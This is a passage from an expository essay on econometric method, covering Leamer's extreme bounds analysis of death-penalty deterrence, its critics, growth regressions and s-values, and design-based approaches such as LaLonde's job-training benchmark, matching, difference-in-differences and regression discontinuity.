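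Leamer used murder rates in 44 American states in 1950, 35 of which carried out executions, rather than Ehrlich's data. The data came from work by his student Walter McManus and are a cross-section, although Angrist and Pischke call this a time-series investigation. He had four variables on punishment, including the probability that a convicted murderer would be executed; four on economic conditions, such as median income and unemployment; and six on social conditions, such as the share of young people and whether the state was in the South.

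A regression with all of these gave −13.22, or about thirteen fewer murders per execution, with a standard error of 7.2. Leamer then imagined five readers with different views about what causes murder. The right winger is sure only that punishment matters, for instance, while the bleeding heart blames poverty and doubts everything else. Each of them sorts the variables differently and gets different bounds:

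| Reader | Variables the reader treats as important | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution only | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

(Leamer let each reader treat the indicator for states that carried out executions as either important or doubtful.)

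For the right winger and the rational maximizer, the sign is not fragile. The other three cannot rule out that executions increase murder, perhaps by brutalizing society. Leamer concluded that any inference about deterrence from these data was too fragile to believe. He added that he had ignored reverse causality: states with many murders may have adopted the death penalty in response.

The formula shows where these ranges come from. For both the bleeding heart and the crime-of-passion reader, the midpoint is −6.61, half of −13.22, because both treat the probability of execution as doubtful. Their regression with no doubtful variables leaves it out, which sets its coefficient to zero. Their bounds therefore have to include zero whatever the data, so two of the three fragile verdicts follow solely from how these readers sort the variables. The eye-for-an-eye reader's verdict is more informative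 because this reader includes the probability of execution in every regression and still gets a positive estimate from some combinations of the other variables.

The "not fragile" verdicts also need some care. The full estimate has a t-value of only 1.84, and its conventional 95% interval runs from about −27.6 to 1.2. The right winger has shown that the sign survives any choice among the doubtful variables, but sampling error alone leaves the sign uncertain.

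Ehrlich and Zhiqiang Liu returned to the dispute in 1999. They applied extreme bounds analysis to data on consumption, production and investment in education, and argued that the method was at fault because it would make even basic economic laws, such as the law of demand, look fragile. Their argument is a fair warning against treating a fragile result as evidence that an effect does not exist. But a fragile estimate only means that a particular data set and range of assumptions do not settle the question.

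### The objections of 1985 and Leamer's reply

The best-known attack on the method is *What will take the con out of econometrics?* (1985), by Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker. It was a response to Thomas Cooley and Stephen LeRoy, who had applied extreme bounds analysis to the demand for money. McAleer and his co-authors agreed that applied econometrics was in a bad state but thought Leamer's solution was wrong. They objected mainly that the extreme estimates come from highly arbitrary restrictions on the parameters. To reach −22.56, for example, the right winger has to control for one specially chosen weighted sum of the economic and social variables, which no economist would propose as a control for any other reason.

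In a discussion paper with the same title, McAleer and Pagan showed that the bounds are functions of the F-statistic for deleting the doubtful variables. (The χ² in the formula above is F times the number of doubtful variables.) They concluded that the method provides no information that traditional methods lack. In 1990, Trevor Breusch derived a version of the formula that uses only standard regression output. As Ericsson reports it, the bounds are narrow if dropping the doubtful variables barely worsens the fit or barely changes the precision of the focus coefficient.

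The bounds still seem to have some use. A reader could work them out from both estimates, both standard errors and the chi-square statistic, but few would think to do it, and the published tables of the time often left out the chi-square statistic.

The more damaging objection is that the bounds include models that fit the data very badly. In the formula, a larger χ² widens the bounds. But a large χ² means that the doubtful variables clearly help explain the outcome, so an analyst has most reason to distrust the regressions that omit them. Suppose the worked example has five doubtful variables. A standard 5% test would reject dropping all five if χ² exceeded about 11. The sign is sturdy when χ² is 9, where the analyst could reasonably drop them, but fragile when χ² is 49, where dropping them is indefensible on grounds of fit. The same problem appears in Leamer's table. The bleeding heart's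 bounds imply a χ² of about 28 for ten doubtful variables, and in a sample of 44 states a value above about 22 is enough to reject dropping them all.

More data do not solve this. If the sample quadruples, χ² roughly quadruples while the fall in variance shrinks to a quarter, so their product stays roughly the same. This is appropriate if the bounds measure misspecification uncertainty, which does not shrink with the sample either. But an analyst who learns beyond reasonable doubt that a variable matters will also keep getting the same wide bounds until they move that variable to the important list.

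Ericsson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gives an artificial example in which the focus variable has a true coefficient of 1, the doubtful variable has a true coefficient of −3, and the two have the same variance and a correlation of 0.5. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out the doubtful variable gives a focus coefficient of 1 + (−3 × 0.5) = −0.5. The extreme bounds are therefore about −0.5 and 1.0, and the sign is fragile, but only because the analysis compares the full model, which is correct, with one that wrongly omits the doubtful variable. With 100 observations, the full regression would typically estimate the focus coefficient with a standard error of about 0.12 and a t-value above eight.

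The opposite mistake is also possible, because the bounds don't account for variables that are missing from every regression. On the farm, if light is unmeasured, the bounds for fertilizer could stay close to 3 and exclude the true value of 2, whatever the analyst does with the other variables. Ericsson concludes that sturdiness in Leamer's sense provides no information about whether the correct model is among those examined.

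How the analyst sorts variables into important and doubtful matters for the same reason. If Ericsson's analyst had called the doubtful variable important, the bounds would have collapsed to a single estimate of about 1. Moving a variable from the important list to the doubtful one can only widen the bounds or leave them unchanged, because it adds regressions without removing any. In Leamer's table, the rational maximizer's range is 5.67 murders wide, and it grows to 21.70 when the economic variables are treated as doubtful, as they are for the right winger. A researcher who wants a sturdy result can therefore keep the doubtful list short, and a critic can lengthen it. McAleer and Pagan thought this arbitrariness exactly paralleled the selective reporting the method was supposed to replace.

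That comparison is not quite fair to Leamer. A researcher who reports extreme bounds has to publish the two lists, so the choice isn't hidden as it is when someone reports one favourite regression. A critic can then dispute a particular variable and recompute the bounds. This was much of the reason Leamer gave results for five readers instead of one.

Several economists tried to keep the method while excluding badly fitting models. Leamer and Leonard had already suggested considering only estimates inside a 95% confidence region around the full regression, and Cooley and LeRoy used this version. Clive Granger and Harald Uhlig later proposed a minimum R², the share of the outcome's variation that a model explains. Either rule would remove the fragility from Ericsson's example. McAleer and Michael Veall also pointed out that the bounds are themselves estimates, and found that their standard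 errors can be large.

Limiting the bounds to models that fit well is also risky, because a variable can improve the fit and still not belong in the regression. In the school studies, for instance, a test of fit could reject every regression that omits spending per pupil, even though controlling for spending distorts the class-size coefficient.

McAleer, Pagan and Volker themselves proposed choosing a general model, simplifying it and then rigorously evaluating the preferred version, which is close to Hendry's approach. Leamer replied in the same issue with "Sensitivity Analyses Would Help". He objected that this method follows one ad hoc path through many possible models. In his account, the researcher sets many coefficients to zero because they miss an arbitrary level of significance, then runs diagnostic tests that can outnumber the observations. Leamer asked what anyone could infer from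 a model that had survived this process.

Leamer also argued that economists already studied fragility, but did so badly. After Ehrlich's paper, one critic varied the control variables, others the observations, and another the treatment of reverse causality. The paper drew these critics only because its subject was important, and Leamer thought the result was haphazard and confusing. He wanted each study to include its own organized analysis of fragility. Its conclusions would count as sturdy only if the range of assumptions was wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of estimates was narrow enough to be useful.

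The two sides were partly addressing different problems. Hoover and Perez's simulations suggest that a disciplined general-to-specific search can recover the right variables when the data set contains them, and in that case Leamer's bounds are needlessly wide. His complaint is stronger when several different models pass all the tests, or when the analyst suspects that none of them is right.

### Two million growth regressions

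Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others gave extreme bounds analysis its most demanding test. They had roughly a hundred countries to compare and dozens of plausible explanations, including education, inflation, religion and revolutions. By the early 1990s, published regressions supported many of these explanations.

Ross Levine and David Renelt (1992) checked these results with a modified version of extreme bounds analysis. They extended each bound by about two standard errors to get the widest range of estimates that standard tests would not reject. This addresses McAleer and Veall's complaint about sampling error, but it makes the test even harder to pass. They found that almost all the published relationships were fragile. The main exception was investment. Countries that invested a larger share of national income grew faster whichever other variables were in the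 regression.

Xavier Sala-i-Martin thought that hardly any variable could pass such a test, because a variable fails if even one regression among thousands is unfavourable. In his 1997 paper "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions", he kept three variables in every regression and tested 59 others. He combined each of the 59 with every possible set of three from the remaining 58, which makes 30,856 regressions per variable and about 1.8 million in total. He then looked at the whole distribution of each variable's estimates, and counted the variable as related to growth if at least 95% of the distribution lay on one side of zero. By this standard, 22 of the 59 passed.

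The disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give to unusual specifications. In Levine and Renelt's version, a single regression can overturn a result, even if few economists would defend that regression. Sala-i-Martin's version is less sensitive to unusual regressions, but his 95% is not the probability that an effect is real. All the regressions for a variable use the same countries, so they are nowhere near 30,856 independent pieces of evidence. The percentage also depends on the list of candidate variables. Adding five more measures of political instability would change which regressions dominate the distribution, even though nothing about the countries had changed.

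Neither result shows that anything causes growth. Investment may raise growth, but businesses also invest more in countries where they expect fast growth, and that alone could produce a positive coefficient in every regression. Angrist and Pischke make this objection about research on schools. The Coleman Report, a large American study from 1966, presented results from many specifications, with and without controls for family background, and found only a weak association between school resources and achievement. Later studies mostly agreed. None of the specifications separated differences in school resources from other differences between pupils, schools and communities, so the researchers had little basis for a causal claim whichever they chose. Angrist and Pischke consider this a bigger problem than data mining. They say much the same about Ehrlich, who used instrumental variables but did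 not explain why his instruments, such as past police spending, would isolate changes in executions that could reveal an effect on murder. They think sensitivity analysis helped economists somewhat but did not transform the field.

### S-values

Leamer kept working on the method for another three decades. His later version gives a score for sturdiness, the s-value, that a journal could print next to the t-value. A t-value compares an estimate with its sampling uncertainty. An s-value compares the midpoint of a range of estimates with half the width of that range:

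s = midpoint / half-width.

If the s-value is above 1 or below −1, every estimate in the range has the same sign. In the worked example, bounds of 1.3 to 3.7 give an s-value of 2.5 / 1.2, or about 2.1, and bounds of −0.3 to 5.3 give about 0.9. On Leamer's murder data, the s-value is about −4.6 for the rational maximizer, −1.1 for the right winger and −0.3 for the bleeding heart.

The simplest case has two explanatory variables, rescaled to have the same variance, and the analyst either includes or omits the second. Suppose the first has a correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, the second has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome, and the two variables have a correlation of 0.5 with each other. The first variable's coefficient is 0.2 if the second is omitted and (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.6) / (1 − 0.5²), or about −0.13, if it is included. The range between these estimates has a midpoint of 0.03 and a half-width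 of 0.17, which gives an s-value of 0.2, so the coefficient's sign depends on whether the analyst includes the second variable.

Leamer connects this to a theorem he published in 1975, which shows that dropping one variable from a regression cannot change the sign of another coefficient if that coefficient's t-value is larger in absolute size than the dropped variable's. An analyst can therefore learn something about sturdiness from an ordinary regression table by comparing a coefficient's t-value with the other t-values as well as with the usual threshold of 2. In Ericsson's example, the focus coefficient's t-value is above eight, but the doubtful variable's is about 26, so the theorem does not rule out a sign change.

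Leamer (2016), in *S-values*, extended the score to regressions with many variables. The analyst states a range for the expected R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the variables should explain together, instead of sorting the variables into important and doubtful. Once all the variables are rescaled to a common variance, this range limits how large their coefficients are likely to be, and so limits the estimates that a reader could reasonably reach. Leamer proposed three standard ranges, each with its own set of s-values. Standard ranges leave researchers less freedom to get the answer they want by choosing which variables to call doubtful.

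Standard ranges also have a drawback. *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* argued in 1983 that conventions make inference less whimsical but can make it less relevant. Leamer's example was ridge regression, which pulls all coefficients towards zero in the same way, when an analyst usually has reasons to treat them differently. S-values are open to a similar criticism, since they also centre every coefficient on zero. An economist who is confident that education matters for growth, and doubts that the size of the polar ice cap does, has to leave that knowledge out of the analysis.

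Carlos Cinelli wrote the software package *sValues*, which computes the scores. Its example is again economic growth, with 67 explanatory variables for 87 countries from 1960 to 1996. Some variables have sturdy signs under the most optimistic of the three ranges, but none do under the other two. Only one variable, a measure of the price of investment goods, has both an s-value beyond 1 and a t-value beyond 2. According to the package's documentation, an analyst would need stronger prior information about which variables matter to learn the sign of almost any other coefficient.

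## Research design: judging an estimate by how the treatment was assigned

In the growth regressions, an economist could test whether investment raises growth without asking why some countries invested more than others. Economists who take a design-based approach ask that first. A research design consists of a source of variation in the treatment and an argument that comparing outcomes across that variation reveals a causal effect. The causal claim rests mainly on how people, schools or plots came to get the treatment, not on a model of the outcome.

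Suppose a supplier delivers only half the fertilizer the farmer ordered, and the farmer spreads it on the plots with even numbers in the land register. If the numbers are unrelated to the quality of the land and there are many plots, even and odd plots should get about the same light. This makes r close to zero in the formula for omitted-variable bias, g × r. r should also be close to zero for soil depth, drainage and everything else the farmer has never measured.

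Control variables remove such biases only one at a time, and specification tests can miss them altogether. A good design reduces misspecification uncertainty (Leamer's M), whereas sensitivity analysis only shows how that uncertainty affects the estimate.

Researchers still have to defend the argument for a design. If the surveyor gave even numbers to the plots on the sunny side of the lane, the comparison would mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of sunlight, and nobody could tell from the yields alone. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, describe the assumptions behind causal claims as inherently untestable, so researchers have to support them with knowledge of the subject.

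### Angrist and Pischke's thesis

Angrist and Pischke argue that empirical microeconomics became more credible after 1983 mainly because of better research design, rather than the sensitivity analysis Leamer recommended. Leamer regarded the randomized trial as the ideal, but he did not advise economists to run trials or look for natural experiments, which are events or rules outside the researcher's control that assign a treatment almost as if at random. In one of Angrist and Pischke's examples, Chicago scheduled the demolition of public housing in a way unrelated to the characteristics of the projects or their residents, so a researcher could use the timing to study how public housing affected the people who lived in it.

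Most of their evidence is examples like this. Their one count comes from a text search of the economics database EconLit for "empirical strategy", "identification strategy", "research design" or "control group", which gave 19 hits for 1970–1989 and 742 for 1990–2009. They concede that an author who uses the term "research design" may not have a good one, and that some older studies had good designs without the vocabulary. The count is also not adjusted for the larger number of papers economists published in the later period. It is good evidence that economists changed what they write about, but weaker evidence that their estimates became more accurate.

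Better data could explain some of the improvement. Ehrlich's 1975 study of the death penalty used 35 annual observations, while John Donohue and Justin Wolfers, thirty years later, used a panel of American states from 1934 to 2000. Angrist and Pischke accept that better data helped, along with more robust methods of estimation. The effects of better data and better design are hard to separate, because many designs need a lot of data. For example, a researcher who compares only schools with 38 to 43 pupils in a year group has to start with many schools.

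But economists had some large data sets before they had good designs. One was the Coleman Report's sample of American schools, and its size did nothing to remove confounding.

A more direct way to test the thesis is to compare design-based estimates with those from elaborate models. To predict how a merger will affect prices, economists often estimate the demand for each product, assume a form of competition between the firms, and simulate the industry with and without the merger. Angrist and Pischke cite comparisons for airlines, breakfast cereals, motor oil and syrup in which the simulations poorly matched later evidence on prices. In a similar comparison for a new brand of toilet paper, one of three models did reasonably well. But most of these comparisons assume that the design-based estimate is accurate, which is part of what the thesis is meant to establish, so a randomized trial makes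 a better benchmark.

### The job-training comparison

Robert LaLonde used such a trial, the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the mid-1970s, it offered jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to Americans with very poor prospects of finding work: women who had spent years on welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and high-school dropouts. Participants worked in crews of three to five and met regularly with a counsellor. The programme cost between about $6,800 and $9,100 per person in 1982 dollars. Its administrators chose at random which qualified applicants got a place.

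The two groups were very similar beforehand. In the year before training, women with a place in the programme had earned $393 on average and women without one $395. In 1978, after the programme, the men who had taken part earned $5,976 on average and the men in the control group $5,090, so the estimated effect was $886. The estimated effect for women, whose earnings LaLonde measured in 1979, was $851.

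LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, then put the control group aside and evaluated the programme as an econometrician without a trial would have done. He took comparison groups from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the standard methods of the time. These are his estimates for men, in 1982 dollars:

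| Method | Experimental controls | PSID men | CPS men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in 1978 earnings | 886 | −15,578 | −8,870 |
| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | 798 | −8,067 | −4,416 |
| Difference in earnings growth, 1975 to 1978 | 847 | 425 | 1,714 |
| Same, adjusted for age | 856 | −749 | 195 |
| Difference in 1978 earnings, adjusted for 1975 earnings | 897 | −2,380 | −1,543 |
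| Same, also adjusted for age, schooling and race | 802 | −2,119 | −1,102 |
| Adjusted for all recorded variables | 662 | −1,228 | −805 |

The choice of method hardly matters with the experimental controls, but with the survey groups it can make a useful programme appear to reduce its trainees' earnings by thousands of dollars a year. This is mainly because the men in the surveys earned much more to begin with. In 1975 they earned an average of $19,056 in the PSID and $13,650 in the CPS, compared with $3,066 for the future trainees.

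The surveys' large samples did not make the estimates accurate. The CPS group had almost 16,000 men, and the simple difference in earnings had a standard error of only $562, but it differed from the experimental result by almost $9,800. LaLonde also tried smaller groups that resembled the trainees more closely. One consisted of 305 men who were unemployed in 1976 and had been below the poverty line in 1975. The estimates from this group were less extreme, but they still ranged from −$1,637 to $1,466.

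The experimental benchmark is also an estimate. For men, its standard error was $476, so the 95% interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. Interviewers also couldn't find some participants for follow-up (at 27 months, they reached 72% of the treatment group and 68% of the control group), although LaLonde thought any resulting bias was small. This uncertainty makes it hard to reject an estimate such as $195, but it is too small to explain an estimate of −$8,067.

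### Why specification tests did not find the right answer

Few econometricians in 1986 would have believed every number in the table. They would have used specification tests to eliminate some of the models, and LaLonde considered whether those tests would have led them to the right model.

The obvious test uses earnings from before the programme. Training that starts in 1976 cannot affect earnings in 1975, so a method that controls properly for the differences between trainees and the comparison group should find no effect on 1975 earnings. Researchers now call this a placebo test.

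LaLonde's results for women show how the test can go wrong in both directions. One comparison group was female household heads in the PSID who had received welfare in 1975. Controlling for age, schooling and race, LaLonde estimated an effect of $870 using this group, only $19 from the experimental result. But the same method found a gap of about $1,500 in 1975 earnings, before the training, so few econometricians would have reported the $870.

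LaLonde then kept only the women in this group who were also out of work in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', and the difference was not significant, so they passed the test. All seven methods also gave similar estimates of the effect, between $2,915 and $3,145, but these were roughly 3.5 times the experimental result.

The women's later earnings explain the error. In 1975 the women in this comparison group earned $937 on average and the women in the experimental control group earned $877. By 1979 the comparison group earned $1,602 and the control group $3,819, although neither had been in the programme. Women who applied for the programme were evidently going to increase their earnings without it, perhaps because they were keener or more able to work. They were also about seven years younger on average. A test on 1975 earnings could not detect the difference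 between the groups because it appeared only later.

The timing of applications causes a similar problem. People often apply for training after a bad year. The men in the full experimental sample had earned about $2,900 two years before training and $1,500 the year before. Some of that fall was probably temporary. If so, a comparison of earnings growth includes a recovery that would have happened without the programme. This is why LaLonde thought econometricians would distrust the third row of the table, even though it contains some of the estimates closest to the truth.

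He also tried James Heckman's more complicated method, which models the decision to take part as well as earnings. The estimates moved somewhat closer to the benchmark, but they were imprecise and still varied widely with the choice of variables.

LaLonde said he was following Leamer's and Hendry's advice by examining how sensitive the estimates were to the specification, so his paper is also a test of sensitivity analysis. It worked for men, because a reader who saw all the estimates would have called the inference fragile and suspended judgement. For women, the last comparison group gave an inference that looked sturdy but was wrong by about $2,100. This supports Angrist and Pischke's view that stability across specifications cannot replace a good comparison group.

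### Matching and the later reanalyses

Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that specification tests could at least rule out the worst estimators. Many of the remaining estimators fitted well but gave different results. In *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* (1999), Dehejia and Wahba tried to improve the comparison group instead.

They used the propensity score, the probability that a person with given characteristics is in the treatment group. A high-school dropout who earned nothing in 1974 and 1975 has a high score, and a married man with a steady job has a score close to zero. Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin had proved in 1983 that among people with the same propensity score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in the treated and untreated groups. A researcher can therefore match each trainee to a survey respondent with a similar score instead of matching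 separately on characteristics such as age, schooling and race. The comparison excludes survey respondents who resemble no trainee.

Matching only adjusts for recorded characteristics. To interpret the result as causal, the researcher has to assume unconfoundedness, meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is as good as random. Matching improves on regression as a way of adding controls because it relies less on a straight-line model, but it doesn't create a natural experiment.

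Dehejia and Wahba thought one year of past earnings was too little for this purpose, so they kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were also available. That left 185 trainees and 260 controls. The experimental effect in this group was $1,794, about twice LaLonde's figure, because the group contained more men who had joined early or been unemployed beforehand. The matched estimates came close to the experimental effect.

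Smith and Todd (2005), in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, found that this success depended heavily on which men were in the sample and which variables went into the score. The method that performed best in their study combined matching with a comparison of changes over time. They thought it did better because it removes biases that stay constant, such as those from trainees and survey respondents living in different places or answering different questionnaires.

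Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that Smith and Todd had taken scores built for one sample and applied them to others. He built a new score for each sample, choosing the variables that best balanced the characteristics of the two groups, without looking at the outcomes. He then checked how far the estimate moved when he used the scores built for the other samples. The results were as follows, in dollars:

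| Sample of trainees | Experiment | Matched to CPS | Matched to PSID | Range with other scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | 886 | 880 | 863 | −1,419 to 247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | 1,794 | 1,589 | 1,869 | 1,283 to 1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | 2,717 | 2,705 | 2,711 | −77 to 1,494 |

Dehejia concluded that a careful researcher without a trial would trust the estimates in the middle row, where they are fairly stable, and reject the others. But the rejected estimates include the four closest to the experimental result, all within $25 of it. The standard errors of those four ranged from about $800 to $1,500, so agreement this close must be partly luck. Stability was also misleading for the women in LaLonde's data. Everyone who has reanalysed these data already knew the experimental result, which no researcher has in an ordinary study.

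Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, repeated the exercise with ten modern estimators, some based on machine learning. They put most weight on overlap, which means that every kind of person in the treatment group also appears in the comparison group. Without overlap, estimating what a trainee would have earned without the training requires extrapolating from very different people. So they trimmed the samples, dropping trainees without a counterpart in the survey and survey respondents unlike any trainee. With 185 trainees, cutting the comparison group from almost 16,000 men to 185 raises the standard error by only about 40%, because the small number of trainees already limited the precision.

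After trimming, the estimators largely agreed. In the CPS version of Dehejia and Wahba's sample, they also agreed with the experiment. In the PSID version, their estimates were negative, while the experimental estimate for the same trimmed group of trainees was $306 (the standard errors were too large to rule out chance). Most of the estimates were also negative in LaLonde's original sample of men. Imbens and Xu regard the famous success with the CPS as an outlier and worry that it gave researchers false confidence.

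Their placebo tests support the same conclusion. They treated 1975 earnings as the outcome and adjusted for the other characteristics, including 1974 earnings. The experimental comparison correctly found almost no effect. Every estimator that used survey respondents found a large negative effect, even in the CPS sample, where the same estimators had done well on 1978 earnings. A researcher without the trial would therefore have had good reason to distrust their estimates.

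The estimators were even worse at estimating how the effect varied between trainees. In the experiment, the estimated effects for men with different characteristics ranged from about −$240 to $3,800. With the CPS comparison group, they ranged from about −$5,700 to $7,100 before trimming, even though the average was almost right.

Imbens and Xu think studies without trials can be credible. They also examined data from a study of how winning a large lottery prize in Massachusetts affects earnings from work. Big winners differed from small winners, probably because some bought more tickets or were likelier to answer the survey, but the data included six years of earlier earnings and passed the placebo tests easily. A lottery is close to random assignment, whereas people apply to a job programme for reasons that also affect their earnings. The same statistical methods can therefore give a credible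 estimate in the lottery study and an unreliable one in a study of a job programme.

### Randomized trials and the people who leave them

A randomized trial is the simplest research design. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average at the start, but researchers must also assume that the groups stay comparable until the outcome is measured. To look for problems, they usually compare the groups' characteristics before treatment and check how many people left each group and who they were.

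Attrition can make a treatment appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose half the pupils in a school would score 60 and half would score 40, whatever the size of their class. The average is 50 in both small and large classes. Now suppose some parents dislike the large classes, and of the 100 pupils in them, 20 of the 50 strong ones leave for private schools. The large-class average falls to (30 × 60 + 50 × 40) / 80, or 47.5, so small classes appear to raise scores by 2.5 points.

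This was a concern in Tennessee's STAR experiment of the 1980s, the best-known trial of class size. Schools randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils, from kindergarten to third grade, to small classes of about 15 or regular classes of about 25. Only about half of the children who started in kindergarten stayed for all four years. Some children moved from regular to small classes after the assignment, in some cases because their parents had complained. Nobody had tested the children beforehand, so researchers could only check that the groups were similar in characteristics such as age, race and family poverty.

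Alan Krueger reanalysed the data in 1999. To deal with the switching, he compared children according to the class they were first assigned to, whichever class they ended up in. That preserves the random assignment, though it understates the effect of being in a small class. For children who had left, he filled in the missing scores with their last recorded rank, and the result hardly changed. Angrist and Pischke consider this clear evidence that smaller classes raised achievement.

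The imputation works if the children who left would have kept roughly the same rank. This is an assumption about the outcome, so even this trial depends to some extent on a model. Angrist and Pischke make a similar point about the income-support experiments in Seattle, Denver and Gary, which were seriously damaged by attrition and misreported incomes. They agree with Leamer that trials and other studies differ in degree, and accept that a good observational study can be more convincing than a badly run trial.

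### Difference-in-differences and the minimum wage

Many policies apply to a whole state at once, so researchers cannot randomize them. In a difference-in-differences study, the researcher takes the change over time in a group affected by a policy and subtracts the change in an unaffected group. This removes any fixed difference between the groups and any change that affected both equally.

In April 1992, New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept $4.25. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the increase and again towards the end of the year. Counting a part-time job as half a full-time one, they found these averages per restaurant:

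| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |
| Difference | −2.89 | −0.14 | +2.75 |

Using unrounded figures, Card and Krueger reported a gain of 2.76 jobs per restaurant, with a standard error of 1.36. Their 1994 paper caused a long argument because the textbook model of a competitive labour market predicts that a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

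The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. Here, it assumes that New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost about two jobs each. Most of the estimated effect comes from the fall in Pennsylvania, so the result depends heavily on whether New Jersey would have had a similar fall. If the economy weakened more in Pennsylvania than in New Jersey that year, the estimate is too high, and the standard error of 1.36 does not account for this risk.

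The usual check is to compare trends in the two groups over several periods before the policy. Card and Krueger had only one survey from before the increase, so they couldn't do this with their own data. But they also compared New Jersey's lower-wage restaurants with others in the state that already paid at least $5 an hour and so had little reason to react to the new law. The result was similar, which is some evidence against the explanation that only Pennsylvania had a bad year.

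The diagnostic worked better in Justine Hastings's study of how California petrol prices changed when the large company ARCO took over the independent Thrifty stations. She compared stations that had a Thrifty nearby with stations that did not. According to Angrist and Pischke, prices in the two groups moved almost perfectly in parallel before the takeover, in both Los Angeles and San Diego, and afterwards rose sharply at the stations that had competed with Thrifty.

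In both cases the most serious challenge came from new data. Other researchers could not replicate Hastings's result with a different source of prices. David Neumark and William Wascher collected payroll records from fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and in 2000 they reported that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania, whereas Card and Krueger's survey implied a rise of about 13%. Neumark and Wascher argued that telephone answers about staffing were unreliable, since employment fluctuated far more in the survey than in the payrolls. Card and Krueger replied that the payroll sample was unrepresentative. Using records that employers file with the government, they concluded that the minimum-wage increase probably had little or no effect on fast-food employment.

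The original estimate of 2.76 extra jobs did not hold up well, but the official records did not show the large job losses that some critics expected either. Both sides used the same research design and argued about how to measure employment and which restaurants to include. Better records could resolve much of that disagreement, so this dispute was easier to settle than the one over Ehrlich's regressions. The question of whether Pennsylvania was the right comparison for New Jersey remained unsettled.

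### Regression discontinuity and class size

Some rules assign a treatment by whether a number is above or below a cutoff. People just above the cutoff are often very similar to people just below it, so comparing their outcomes is a little like running a trial. Researchers in education invented this method, the regression discontinuity design, in 1960. Cinelli and colleagues note that it stayed a niche topic for decades before spreading through the social and biomedical sciences.

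Joshua Angrist and Victor Lavy used it in 1999 to study class size in Israel, where schools could not put more than 40 pupils in a class. A school with 40 pupils in a grade can teach them in a single class, but one with 41 has to split them into two classes that average 20.5. The same thing happens at every multiple of 40:

| Pupils in the grade | Classes | Average class size |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 40 |
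| 41 | 2 | 20.5 |
| 80 | 2 | 40 |
| 81 | 3 | 27 |
| 120 | 3 | 40 |
| 121 | 4 | 30.25 |

If small classes help, average scores should jump as enrolment passes each cutoff. Schools did not follow the rule exactly, so actual class sizes fell by less than in the table. Researchers therefore divide the jump in scores by the actual drop in class size, which is an application of instrumental variables. If scores rise by 2 points and classes shrink by 10 pupils on average, the estimated effect is 0.2 points per pupil. Angrist and Lavy found that smaller classes raised scores substantially in fourth and fifth grade, but not in third.

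The design assumes that everything else that affects scores changes smoothly as enrolment passes the cutoff. This assumption would fail if families could choose which side of the cutoff they were on. A parent who knows that a school has 40 pupils in the grade might enrol their child as the forty-first to get a small class, and parents who plan this carefully may also help more with homework.

Angrist and Pischke describe three diagnostics. Researchers can look for schools, or certain kinds of pupils, bunched just past the cutoff. They can check that family background doesn't jump there. They can also repeat the estimate on narrower and narrower ranges of enrolment, since schools with 39 and 41 pupils should be more alike than schools with 30 and 50.

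Miguel Urquiola and Eric Verhoogen found a problem when they ran these checks in Chile, where a similar rule limited classes to 45 students. Class sizes dropped sharply at the cutoffs, but household characteristics also changed sharply there. Most Chilean schools were private, which gave wealthier families the opportunity and a reason to choose schools just past a cutoff. A researcher who looked only at test scores would have attributed some of the effect of wealth to small classes.

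Angrist and Pischke said in 2010 that the Israeli schools did not have this problem, and they cited the Israeli result as one of several that broadly agreed. Studies with reasonable designs in several countries, including the one in Tennessee, implied that reducing a class by ten pupils raises individual scores by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, though Angrist and Pischke mentioned exceptions. This agreement was some of their best evidence that design-based results accumulate into reliable knowledge.

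Angrist, Lavy and two co-authors tested the Israeli result again in 2019, in *Maimonides' Rule Redux*, with much larger samples from 2002 to 2011. They found no effect of class size. Enrolments now bunched just past the cutoffs, so the researchers used children's birthdays to work out how many pupils each school should have had, and applied the rule to those numbers. The estimated effect was still close to zero, and precise enough that sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

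Sorting therefore doesn't seem to explain why the newer result differs. Class size may have mattered less in Israeli schools by the 2000s, or the 1999 estimate may have been partly due to chance. A good design protects against confounding at the cutoff but not against chance, and it can't guarantee that an effect will be the same ten years later. The new result also weakens the agreement that Angrist and Pischke described, although the Tennessee trial and several other studies still support it.

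### The death penalty again

The American moratorium of the 1970s gave later researchers a clearer source of variation in executions than Ehrlich had used. Canada abolished the death penalty for murder in July 1976, the same month the U.S. Supreme Court ended the moratorium.

John Donohue and Justin Wolfers used this in a 2005 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. They plotted murder rates in both countries over half a century. If the death penalty strongly deters murder, the two lines should diverge when the countries' policies diverge. Angrist and Pischke report that the lines instead moved roughly in parallel through all the changes in American law. The Canadian rate was much lower throughout, but a difference-in-differences comparison allows for that.

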